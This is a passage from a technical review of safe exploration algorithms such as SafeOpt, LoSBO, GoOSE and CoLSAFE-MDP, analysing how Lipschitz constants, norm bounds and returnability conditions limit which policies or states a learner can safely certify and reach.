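So g₂ has a smaller norm than the true function g, and any B that allows g also allows g₂. Subtracting c·k(·, a) works the same way at any safe policy a, for any c between g(a) and 2g(a).

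On [1, 3], g and g₂ differ by at most 3e⁻⁸, or about 0.001, and the difference is largest at a = 3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 107,000 trials, all at the edge of the safe region. With 50 trials, the learner is at most about 3 percentage points more likely to leave [1, 3] under g than under g₂. If its chance of failing under g₂ is at most 5%, its chance of reaching the right region under g is at most about 8%. With a length scale of 0.5, detecting the same change at 7 would take around 10²⁶ trials.

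The objection is therefore right in the limit of infinitely many trials. For this kernel, crossing the gap is possible in principle but takes too many trials. Even with 107,000 trials, a learner would be relying on the third decimal place of g. If a motor warmed up during the run and shifted the safety value by 0.001, the learner could draw the wrong conclusion about a policy four length scales away.

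### What safety costs within reach

Even where the learner can reach the best policy, staying safe may take extra trials. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, calculate how many for a drug-dosing problem. A scientist wants to know which of several drugs works best at its highest safe dose. In the simplest version, a dose a of drug i has an average effect of aθ_i and an average side effect of aμ_i, and the side effect must stay at or below a limit γ. The scientist knows a safe starting dose for each drug but not θ or μ. The best safe effect of drug i is γθ_i/μ_i, and Δ_i is how far this falls short of the best drug's.

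Writing i* for the best drug, and with a noise variance of 1 and no upper limit on the dose other than safety, they prove that the expected number of trials is at least

(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ_{i≠i*} (1 + θ_{i*}²/μ_{i*}² + θ_i²/μ_i²)/Δ_i².

Here δ is the allowed probability of naming the wrong drug. The 1 in the numerator accounts for the trials usually needed to show that one option is worse than another. Wang and colleagues attribute the other two terms to the trials needed to find the safety threshold. For two drugs whose best safe effects are 2.0 and 1.8, with γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 290 trials, while the usual term alone would give 35.

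Most of this is not due to caution. The proof allows the learner to use any safe dose from the start, although the learner isn't told that these doses are safe, so the bound includes nothing for working up slowly from a low dose. Wang and colleagues' algorithm does work up slowly. When the side-effect limit restricts every drug, the algorithm still matches the bound except for constant and logarithmic factors and an added term that grows if the starting doses or γ are very small. Caution adds little here because side effects only increase with the dose, so the safe doses of each drug form a single interval that includes the known starting dose, with no gap to cross.

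Some of the difficulty remains even if failures during the trials don't matter. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the option finally chosen be safe, to within a small tolerance. Its algorithm still has to show that every other option is either unsafe or worse than a safe one, whichever is easier to show. For example, it rejects a nearly optimal option because it is clearly unsafe, and a barely unsafe option because it performs badly.

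The number of extra trials that caution requires is less clear when a trial of one option also gives information about others. Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, study a linear problem in which every trial must be safe, such as setting the power of a group of base stations while keeping a minimum quality of service. Their method starts with trials at levels already known to be safe, and this phase lasts until the set of options it can show to be safe includes the best safe option. The phase adds a term to their upper bound on the number of trials. They write that the lower bound with safety constraints "is not clear", so a better method might avoid some of the extra trials.

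### Learning what is catastrophic without trying it

Liaw and Plaut ask how a learner can find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In each round of their model, an agent receives an input and either commits by running an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing is positive at the origin, which represents familiar inputs, and changes by at most L per unit of distance from it.

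One of their impossibility proofs also uses two worlds. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the origin. In one world, committing always earns 1. In the other, the reward for committing falls steadily with distance and is 1 − LT at every input the agent sees. A fair coin decides which world is real. An agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least (LT − 1)/2, and one that never commits has at least T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the expected regret is at least about 500 either way.

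When most inputs are closer to the origin, the agent can learn something. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes. Inside the ball, the agent commits in each cube until it has evidence that committing there does harm. Outside the ball, it always abstains. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret grows more slowly than T, though only slightly so when the inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, the main term grows as T^(11/12), apart from logarithmic factors.

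The agent never finds out what would happen at the distant inputs. Its guarantee holds because such inputs make up a shrinking share as the ball grows, so the agent loses little on average by abstaining on them. In world 1, by contrast, the learner lacks information about the best policy, which it could otherwise use in every trial, so it loses 0.4 each time. Liaw and Plaut's agent can also lose up to roughly L ln T in a single round inside the ball, so their guarantee is weaker than a ban on failures.

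## How safety margins make the reachable region smaller

A learner that relies on its own safe trials can't leave the region it starts in, and often doesn't get near that region's edge. In the worked example, the left safe region ends at a = 3. Four safety margins limit how close the learner gets to that edge: the measurement accuracy ε, the Lipschitz constant L, the norm bound B and the confidence multiplier β^(1/2). Larger values make the learner more cautious, and large enough values keep it at the seed.

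### Accuracy and the Lipschitz constant

Suppose the candidate policies in the example lie 0.25 apart instead of 0.01. Under SafeOpt's rule, a policy a can certify the next one along only if

g(a) ≥ ε + Lh,

where h is the spacing. The certified set stops growing at the first policy whose safety value falls short of this. With ε = 0.1 and the seed at 2, where g is 1, the result depends heavily on L:

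| Assumed L | Safety value needed for the next step | Right edge of the certified set | Best performance in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.0 (the seed) | 0.4 |

All three values of L are valid because g never changes by more than 1 per unit. But with L = 4, the learner never moves, so it doesn't reach even the local optimum at 2.5.

Setting L higher than necessary shrinks the final reachable region less on a fine grid than on a coarse one. With a spacing of 0.01 and L = 4, the learner reaches 2.87, although it needs many more steps.

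If L is too small, the safety guarantee no longer holds. With L = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.9 on the seed's safety value would certify every candidate from 0.25 to 3.75. That range includes three unsafe policies on each side, the worst with a safety value of −0.75, and SafeOpt tends to try policies at the edge first. With L = 0.25, the certified set would reach the global optimum at 7, but only because the learner had wrongly certified the whole gap.

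The accuracy ε describes how narrow the confidence intervals become before the learner stops, and it plays no part in the rule that certifies policies. If the learner in the example stops at ε = 0.3 instead of 0.1, with L = 2, the right edge is 2.25 and the learner misses the local optimum. A very small ε can't cause a failure, but reaching it takes more trials.

### The norm bound and the multiplier

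B affects safety through the multiplier β^(1/2), which sets the width of every interval. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' formula, the multiplier also depends on the worst-case information γ. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a tighter version that uses only the policies actually tried:

β_n^(1/2) = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance the model assumes. In most of their tests, R and λ were both 0.01, so the second term stays below about 1 for the first 20 trials. With B = 10, the norm bound makes up nearly all of the multiplier.

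A large multiplier shortens each step when the Gaussian process itself certifies policies. Take a squared-exponential kernel with k(a, a) = 1 and length scale ℓ, and suppose the learner knows that the safety value at one policy is exactly 1. From this alone, the model can certify other policies up to a distance of

ℓ √(ln(1 + 1/β)).

This distance is 0.47ℓ for a multiplier of 2, just under 0.25ℓ for 4, and 0.10ℓ for 10. If ℓ is 1 and the candidates lie 0.25 apart, a multiplier of 4 is enough to stop the search at that policy.

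A larger multiplier also requires more measurements. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, narrowing the interval at one policy to a width of 0.1 takes 16 repeated trials with a multiplier of 2 and 400 with a multiplier of 10.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell in 2024, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, such as a small constant (2, 3 or 4). An engineer could look for a good constant by trial and error, but those trials would have to be safe too.

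### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

Fiedler and colleagues first checked whether a multiplier of 2 gives correct intervals. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the true function left its interval somewhere in 27% of the data sets. This rate varied between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. All the measurements came from one quarter of the range, so a large part of the test was extrapolation, which a learner also does when it certifies new policies.

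They then ran the full algorithm under different assumptions, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a true norm of 10. Each run had 20 trials. Performance is the function's value at the learner's final choice, rescaled so that the safety threshold is 0 and the function's maximum is 1.

| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a failure, average | Runs with a failure, worst function | Final performance |
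|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The runs started in the same safe interval as the function's maximum, so no unsafe gap lay between them and it. Even with a correct norm bound, nearly a third of the runs made no progress, and doubling the bound raised this to two thirds.

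The row for B = 2.5 shows how a wrong assumption can go unnoticed. The average failure rate was below the allowed probability δ of 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on one function more than 13% of the runs failed. An engineer with a single machine has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether its failure rate will exceed δ.

A wrong length scale can also void the guarantee. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt with the theoretical multiplier also had failures. They report failures in 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% of runs on the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the worst function's failure rate can't be lower than the average. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, warns that safety depends strongly on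 such Gaussian process settings.

These results fit with SafeOpt's success on real robots. Most functions are less difficult than the worst case, so a multiplier of 2 is usually enough for them. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that the algorithms behave cautiously in practice, which is weaker than the strict guarantee.

### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant alone

Their alternative, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs a valid L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After measuring a safety value y at policy a, it certifies every policy a′ with

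y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0.

Since the true g(a) is at least y − E, the Lipschitz condition guarantees that a′ is safe, with no failure probability δ. The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified policy to try, but a poor model can only waste trials. The user can therefore set the multiplier to 2, or change it during the run, without making the run less safe.

LoSBO had no failures in the tests and performed best. But Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by evaluating each true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do safely on a real machine. The comparison shows how much a good value of L helps, but not how to find one. An L that is too large still stops the search. In the worked example, with L = 4 and a spacing of 0.25, LoSBO could leave the seed only after a reading at the very limit of the noise. LoSBO also has no theorem about how far it will explore, and its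 inventors suspect that it explores badly in some cases.

### Estimating the norm bound from data

Several recent methods use a norm bound but try to learn it. Vignola and colleagues still assume that the bound is known, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* assumes that the norm itself is known.

Measurements alone can't give an upper bound on the true function's norm, so any upper bound needs a further assumption. The learner can calculate the smallest norm among all functions that pass through a set of exact measurements. The true function also passes through them, so its norm is at least this large, but it could be much larger because the function may dip sharply between two measurements.

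*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires. The smallest norm consistent with the data then approaches the true norm at a predictable rate as the sampling grid becomes finer. The method calculates this smallest norm on a series of grids, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates to estimate an upper bound on the true norm. On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, the estimated bound was very close to the true norm and fell below it only once, by about 0.002%.

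This requires data that a safe learner would struggle to collect. Wenzel and colleagues used up to 513 noise-free measurements in one dimension and 6,561 in two, spread over the whole domain. A learner that could take those measurements safely would not need a norm bound. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as an existing control law that an engineer wants to replace with a faster approximation.

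*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimates the bound B during the safe run. After each trial, the learner generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates their norms. It then sets B to one of the largest norms, about the 80th largest with the paper's settings. A neural network can raise B further, but the guarantee does not depend on it. The method builds on *PACSBO*, which had a statistical guarantee for the estimate but no proof that the resulting learner was safe.

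The 2025 proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. This amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function, as the paper acknowledges. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But these functions were random sums of kernels, much like the ones the learner generates, so the test is weak evidence that the assumption fits a real machine. With the paper's settings, the guarantee also allows a failure in about 11% of runs, compared with SafeOpt's usual 1% or 5%.

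The same paper uses local bounds to shrink the margins. Functions often change most sharply where they become unsafe. For example, a system whose state is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step shrinks towards zero, while one with a factor of 1.0001 grows without limit. A norm bound for the whole domain has to allow for these sharp changes even if the learner never reaches them. The local version draws cubes of several sizes around each tried policy and estimates a separate norm in each cube. Its guarantee applies to each cube separately, and a run can involve dozens of cubes.

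On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt did not find the optimum in the allotted trials with B = 25, and it ran unsafe trials with B = 1. The new method found the optimum safely. It also tuned two gains for a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, in 30 trials without a failure.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* does not use the norm. It generates random functions that fit the data and takes their highest and lowest values at each policy as the confidence interval. It is hard to know how many functions are enough. In an example with 1,000 candidate policies, the standard formula requires 21,338. A second method, which counts the functions that touch the edge of the interval, needed only 674 in the final round. The approach can also handle functions with jumps, which methods that rely on a Lipschitz constant can't.

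Here too, the proof assumes that the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the generated ones. The guarantee covers one trial at a time, with a probability of 90% in the experiments. If the errors in different trials were independent, 88% of 20-trial runs could include a failure. Requiring 99.75% for each trial would limit the risk over all 20 trials to 5%, but would take more generated functions and give wider intervals. The method tuned a Furuta pendulum in 20 trials without breaking either of its two angle limits.

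### Why the number of trials grows so fast

SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials is roughly proportional to

βγ · |R̄_0(S0)| / ε²,

where |R̄_0(S0)| again counts the reachable policies. While the certified set stays the same, the learner needs up to about βγ/ε² trials to make all the relevant intervals narrower than ε. Any newly certified policy can start this process again, and in the worst case, policies join the set one at a time. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by at least four.

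A coarser grid requires fewer trials but makes the reachable region smaller. In the worked example with L = 2, a spacing of 0.25 leaves only seven reachable policies. This lowers the right-hand side of the theorem's condition from about 35,000 to about 1,400, but the certified set ends at 2.5 instead of close to 2.9.

This compromise soon stops working with more parameters. A safe region seven policies wide in each of six dimensions contains 117,649 policies, and the right-hand side rises to about 20 million. The learner also has to keep an interval for every candidate. Fiedler and colleagues regard SafeOpt's grid as impractical beyond three parameters.

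Keeping the total number of candidates fixed doesn't help, because the candidates end up too far apart. A list of 10,000 candidates allows 100 settings per parameter when there are two parameters, but only about three when there are eight. The term Lh then becomes so large that a safe candidate is never enough to certify its neighbour. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives this as the reason SafeOpt barely explored on two simulated walking robots with six and eight parameters, even with a norm bound that was too small. The paper's own method places a separate, finer grid in each local cube, and it improved both robots' performance.

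Fiedler and colleagues avoid using a grid. LoSBO's certified set is a union of balls around the tried policies, so their variant LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball with an ordinary gradient-based optimiser. They tested it on functions with two, six and ten parameters. Like Safe-UCB, it always picks the certified policy with the highest upper bound on performance, which made it only slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension.

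### Searching along lines and with swarms

*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) reduces the problem to a series of one-dimensional searches. The method draws a line through the best policy found so far, often in a random direction, and runs SafeOpt along it. It then moves to the best policy on that line and draws another. One Gaussian process covers the whole space, so trials on one line also inform predictions on the next. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues used the method to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser while keeping electron losses below a limit.

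For the version without safety constraints, Kirschner and colleagues prove that the error after K random lines shrinks roughly as

(1/K)^(2/(d_e − 1)),

down to the accuracy of the individual line searches. The effective dimension d_e is the number of independent directions in which the objective really changes. Halving the error takes about four times as many lines if d_e is 5, and about 1,000 times as many if it is 21. Close to an optimum, where the objective is bowl-shaped, progress is much faster.

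In 2017, Duivenvoorden and co-workers introduced another variant, which replaces the grid with a particle swarm, a group of candidate policies that move through the parameter space and gather where the search criterion is highest. The swarm avoids listing every policy, but it can miss parts of the certified set that no particle visits. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the variant's safety guarantees are only heuristic.

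A line search with safety constraints can get stuck even when the safe region is connected. Suppose a controller has two parameters and its safe policies form a U. The left arm covers values of the first parameter from 0 to 1, and the right arm covers 3 to 4. Both arms run from 0 to 4 in the second parameter, and a strip from 0 to 1 joins them at the bottom. Performance rises with the second parameter, and the best policy is at the top of the right arm.

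A learner at the top of the left arm, at (0.5, 4), can draw a line straight across to the right arm, but SafeOpt will stop at the edge of the gap. Lines that lead down the arm stay safe for longer, but none gets further right than about 1.2 before it leaves the U. Every policy on these lines performs worse than the starting point, so the best policy found so far never changes and every new line passes through the same point. SafeOpt on a fine enough two-dimensional grid would reach the right arm, because it also tries poor policies at the edge of the certified set, which would lead it down the left arm and round the bend.

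## States from which the learner cannot return

After each trial, SafeOpt can try any other certified policy. A rover exploring unfamiliar ground has to drive from one place to the next, and it may enter a place it can't leave. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, therefore count a safe state as useful only if a safe path leads to it and another leads away. This requirement can keep a learner from good states even within a single connected safe region.

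### Reachability and returnability

In a Markov decision process, each action takes the learner from its current state s to a next state. We assume for now that the learner knows where every action leads but not which states are safe. The safety value g(s) now depends on the state, and the learner fails whenever it visits a state where g(s) is below zero. Each visit to s gives the learner a noisy measurement of g(s).

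The learner can certify single states much as SafeOpt certifies policies, from lower bounds l_t and a Lipschitz constant L. Write P_{t−1} for the states it was free to visit before the latest measurement. The states it can now show to be safe are

S_t = {s : l_t(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ 0 for some s′ in P_{t−1}}.

The learner may visit a state in S_t only if the state is also reachable and returnable. A state is reachable if a single action leads to it from P_{t−1}, and returnable if the learner can get from it back to P_{t−1} without leaving S_t. To find the returnable states, the learner starts with P_{t−1}, adds every state in S_t from which one action leads into the set built so far, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The states that are both reachable and returnable form the pessimistic safe set, P_t.

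The optimistic safe set contains the states that might still pass the tests. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, build it outwards from the pessimistic set with the same tests, but replace l_t(s′) with u_t(s′) − ε. This assumes that every safety value is as high as the measurements allow, minus ε, the accuracy to which the learner can measure. The learner can stop considering any state that drops out of the optimistic set.

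### A safe cell with no certified way back

Suppose a rover explores six cells of rocky ground, each one unit wide, with these safety values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A (upper) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Row B (lower) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The rover can move left and right along either row. A ramp lets it travel both ways between A1 and B1. In the other two columns, a ledge separates the rows, so the rover can drop from A2 to B2 or from A3 to B3 but can't climb back. The upper row is the safe seed, and L = 1. The rover earns a reward of 10 for each step in B3 and 1 for each step elsewhere.

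All six cells are safe. Once the rover has measured the upper row to within 0.05, it can certify B1 from A1 and B3 from A3, because A1 and A3 each have a lower bound of at least 1 and are 1 unit from the cell below. It cannot certify B2, because the neighbouring cells A2 and B1 have safety values below 1, and A1 and A3 are 1.41 units away.

The only way back from B3 is through B2. The pessimistic safe set therefore consists of A1, A2, A3 and B1, and the rover never visits the best cell, although that cell is known to be safe and is only one move away. The whole loop from A3 through B3, B2 and B1 to A1 is safe, but the rover can't show this. Entering B3 to take a measurement wouldn't help, because the value there is only 0.7.

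Before the rover has measured A2 well, its upper bound there might be 1.3. A2 could then still certify B2, so the optimistic set includes both B2 and B3. When further measurements bring the upper bounds at A2 and B1 below 1, B2 drops out of the set, and B3 with it.

### Returning with high probability

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied a harder case, in which the learner is unsure where its actions lead. They noted that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning the learner can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because it can't fly again afterward.

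Their learner holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible versions of the environment. It explores with one policy until a random recall time and then switches to a return policy. They call an exploration policy safe if some return policy gives

probability of getting back to the home state ≥ p,

where the probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the environment. For the helicopter, p is the chance that it can still land safely when someone ends the experiment.

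The same return policy has to work in every version of the environment. Suppose a valley has two tracks out, exactly one of them is passable, and a wrong choice can't be undone. A way back certainly exists, but a learner that doesn't know which track is passable has only a 50% chance of finding it.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They turn a logical formula into a maze with one stage for each clause. A passage through a stage is open only if a particular variable has the right truth value, and the learner considers all combinations of truth values equally likely. The learner has a non-zero chance of getting home exactly when some combination satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a combination exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

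Their practical method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. For example, a rover's passage home might be open with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently blocked. In the average environment, each attempt to get through succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that kept trying would always get home, and the calculation would miss the risk of a permanent block. The penalty corrects for this. It is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the calculated chance of return is 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method is too cautious here but not unsafe.

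With this change, the learner can first find the best return policy by ordinary planning and then choose an exploration policy that keeps the calculated chance of return at or above p. The learner can miss better exploration policies that meet the original condition but not the stricter one.

They simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured exploration by how much the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps. An explorer without the safety condition soon got stuck in a crater and reduced entropy by 3,214. The reduction was 7,680 with p = 0.98 and 35,975 with p = 0.70. With p = 1, the rover could not explore safely. Requiring a way back helped the rover explore, and loosening that requirement from 0.98 to 0.70 helped it explore further.

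These results have two limitations. The algorithm as printed makes a new plan after every step and takes the learner's current state as the new home state each time, so small risks can add up over a run. The rover stops when its exploration bonus reaches zero, but, as Turchetta and colleagues point out, Moldovan and Abbeel do not guarantee how much of the environment it will have explored by then.

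### Exploring everything within reach

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause obtained such a guarantee in 2016 for finite Markov decision processes with known, deterministic moves. Their method models unknown safety values with a Gaussian process and extends SafeOpt with the tests for reachability and returnability. It then reduces uncertainty along the boundary of the pessimistic set until it has explored everything it can.

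Defining safety by sets of states does not work in general. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which the same state and action belong to both a safe and an unsafe policy, because the danger depends on how often the learner repeats the action. This problem doesn't arise when moves are known and deterministic, because a return path that exists once will always exist.

The 2016 method measures the whole boundary even if the best states lie elsewhere. Turchetta and colleagues' 2019 algorithm, GoOSE, explores towards a goal. An ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety suggests a state from the optimistic set. If the state is already in the pessimistic set, the learner goes there. Otherwise the learner takes measurements that could help certify the state as safe, until the state either joins the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the optimiser suggests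 another state.

GoOSE also makes better use of each measurement. If the states form a chain and the bounds already certify each one from the state before it, the 2016 method adds one state per round, while GoOSE adds the whole chain at once.

Define a reachable set R̄_ε(S0) as for SafeOpt, but with the two path tests included. The guarantee for GoOSE is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never visits an unsafe state and, after a limited number of measurements, has

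R̄_ε(S0) ⊆ optimistic set ⊆ pessimistic set ⊆ R̄_0(S0).

"Fully explored" here means that the learner has certified every state it could ever certify, reach and return from when measuring to accuracy ε. The limit on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's. In the rover example, B3 stays outside the reachable set however small ε is.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with the 2016 method on 64 route-finding tasks on Martian maps. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements to find its first safe path, and its exploration cost was 12.7% as high. An earlier method by Wachi and co-workers had an even lower exploration cost, at 0.7% of the 2016 method's, but it needed more measurements than GoOSE and could not guarantee finding a path where one existed. GoOSE's own guarantee did not strictly apply here, because the tests used a fixed confidence multiplier of 3 and certified states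 with the Gaussian process's own intervals.

### Near-optimal inside the certified space

SNO-MDP, which Wachi and Sui introduced in 2020, aims to earn the most reward over time, a different task from finding a safe path to a goal. According to Murali and colleagues, it first expands the pessimistic set and then optimises the reward within that set, with guarantees of safety and near-optimality. One version stops expanding early if the best policy it can find already leads into the interior of the set.

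SNO-MDP relies on Gaussian processes, and the time needed to update one grows with the cube of the number of measurements. This is a serious burden for a rover with a small computer. Murali and colleagues' method, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps the two phases but estimates each safety value by a weighted average of nearby measurements:

ĝ_t(s) = Σ_τ K(s, s_τ) y_τ / Σ_τ K(s, s_τ).

Here y_τ is the measurement taken at state s_τ, and the weight K is zero for states further than λ from s. The learner stores the two sums for every state. A new measurement at s_τ changes only the sums for states within λ of s_τ, so the time per update does not grow with the number of measurements. The method estimates rewards in the same way.

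Noise adds an error to this average that shrinks with more measurements. The average also includes measurements from neighbouring states with different values, which adds an error of up to Lλ that does not shrink. In the experiments L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so the lower bound was always at least 0.08 below the estimate. On Martian terrain, where the safety limit was a slope of 29 degrees, a cell could therefore help to certify another only if its own slope appeared to be less than about 25 degrees.

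CoLSAFE-MDP's guarantees require known moves, a valid Lipschitz constant for both safety and reward, a safe seed and a known limit on the size of the noise. They do not require an RKHS norm bound. Under these assumptions, the learner stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, and the exploration phase ends after a limited number of moves. In the second phase, the policy's value V satisfies

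V(s) ≥ V*(s) − 2β̄/(1 − γ),

where V adds up future rewards, each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The user chooses the accuracy β̄, which has to be greater than Lλ. With the settings from the experiments and γ = 0.99, the permitted shortfall is therefore more than 16. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so this is a fairly loose guarantee.

Murali and colleagues describe V* as the value of the best policy "restricted to the safe space". In their proof, they compare the learner's policy only with others it could have chosen, all of which stay in the certified set, so the result is near-optimal relative to that set. In the six-cell example, a policy that earns 1 per step among A1, A2, A3 and B1 would count as optimal, although 10 per step is available in B3. "Fully explored" is also a weaker condition here than for GoOSE. The first phase ends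 when the learner knows the safety values inside the certified set accurately enough, but Murali and colleagues do not prove that the set then contains everything within reach.

On a random 20 × 20 grid, CoLSAFE-MDP and SNO-MDP found about equally good rewards, and neither had a failure. They differed more on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain:

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP, early stopping |
|---|---|---|
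| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the second phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward in the second phase | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Failures | 0 | 1 |

Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP, 1,979 against 674. The 1,979 states can't all be different cells, because the grid has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. The comparison also used the version of SNO-MDP that deliberately stops expanding early, which would be expected to certify fewer states. The evidence that CoLSAFE-MDP computes faster is stronger than the evidence that it explores more widely. It also needs more measurements to expand its safe set, which matters if driving is slower than computing.

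### Continuous motion

Cars and drones move continuously, and a grid fine enough to cover their positions, speeds and headings would be enormous. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous motion with known dynamics. It combines reachability and returnability in one condition. A state qualifies if some trajectory starts in a known safe set, passes through the state, and ends back in the safe set within a time T, without leaving the certified states.

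Their learner looks for a qualifying state where the confidence interval for g is at least ε wide. It drives there, takes a measurement and returns. To limit the number of measurements n, they show that the squares of the interval widths w_i at the measured states satisfy

nε² ≤ Σ w_i² ≤ 8β_nγ_n / ln(1 + σ⁻²),

where γ_n is again the most information that n measurements can carry. Each measurement uses up part of a limited total, wherever the learner takes it. The number of candidate states, which made SafeOpt's bound so large, no longer appears. With the noise and accuracy from the earlier SafeOpt example, this lowers the limit on n/(β_nγ_n) from about 35,000 to about 173.

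Once no uncertain state qualifies, the learner has explored every state that it could visit and return from within time T while keeping g at or above ε. States with a safety value between 0 and ε may remain unexplored, and so may states from which returning takes too long.

This guarantee does not hold for every machine. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn in only one direction, with an unsafe region somewhere ahead. The learner has to move the pendulum towards the region to find out where it begins, but by the time the pendulum is close enough, it can't turn back. They exclude such systems by assuming, roughly, that the learner can get right up to the edge of the certified states and still return. Cars and drones usually meet this condition.

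The full algorithm, SageMPC, plans a new trajectory after each measurement without first returning, but every plan still ends in the safe set. For a car, this set can include every certified position where the car can stand still, so returning may just mean braking. The car must also be able to travel between any two of these positions through certified states, so B3 would still not qualify.

SageMPC can also explore towards a goal. It compares the best position in the optimistic set with the best one in the pessimistic set and continues until the second is at least as good. If it simply moved to the best certified position, it could get stuck at a local optimum, as Safe-UCB did. In simulation, SageMPC steered a car around unknown obstacles without a failure. In one test, the requested goal was unsafe, and the car stopped at the best position it could safely reach.

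### When the moves are unknown

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) addresses a different kind of uncertainty. The learner can identify which states break the constraint, but it can't predict exactly where its actions lead. For each state-action pair, it keeps a set of possible next states. A feasible zone is a collection of these pairs in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state also appears in the zone. A learner that stays in the zone therefore always has another safe action.

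A feasible zone does not have to include a way back. Yang and colleagues assume that each run can begin in any state, so a learner that gets stuck in a safe state can start the next run elsewhere. By this standard, B3 would be acceptable if the rover could stand still there.

Their method, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and collecting data throughout that zone to refine the model. Refining the model means removing every possible next state that conflicts with the data or with an assumed Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Suppose that constant is 2 and the learner has seen one state-action pair lead to position 0.5. A pair at a distance of 0.1 from that one must then lead to a position between 0.3 and 0.7. If all those positions are in the zone, the learner can add the new pair to it.

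The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain, so with finitely many states and actions the process must reach an equilibrium. The zone is then "fully explored", meaning that enlarging it would require a better model, which would require data from outside the zone. Removing every impossible transition is NP-hard, so the practical version removes only those that a simpler test identifies and may stop with a smaller zone. On classic control tasks, Yang and colleagues report no constraint violations and an approximate equilibrium within a few rounds.

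They present the equilibrium as the first answer to how far safe exploration can go. Turchetta and colleagues had already answered that question for cases where the moves are known but the safety values are not, so the new result is better understood as an answer for unknown dynamics.

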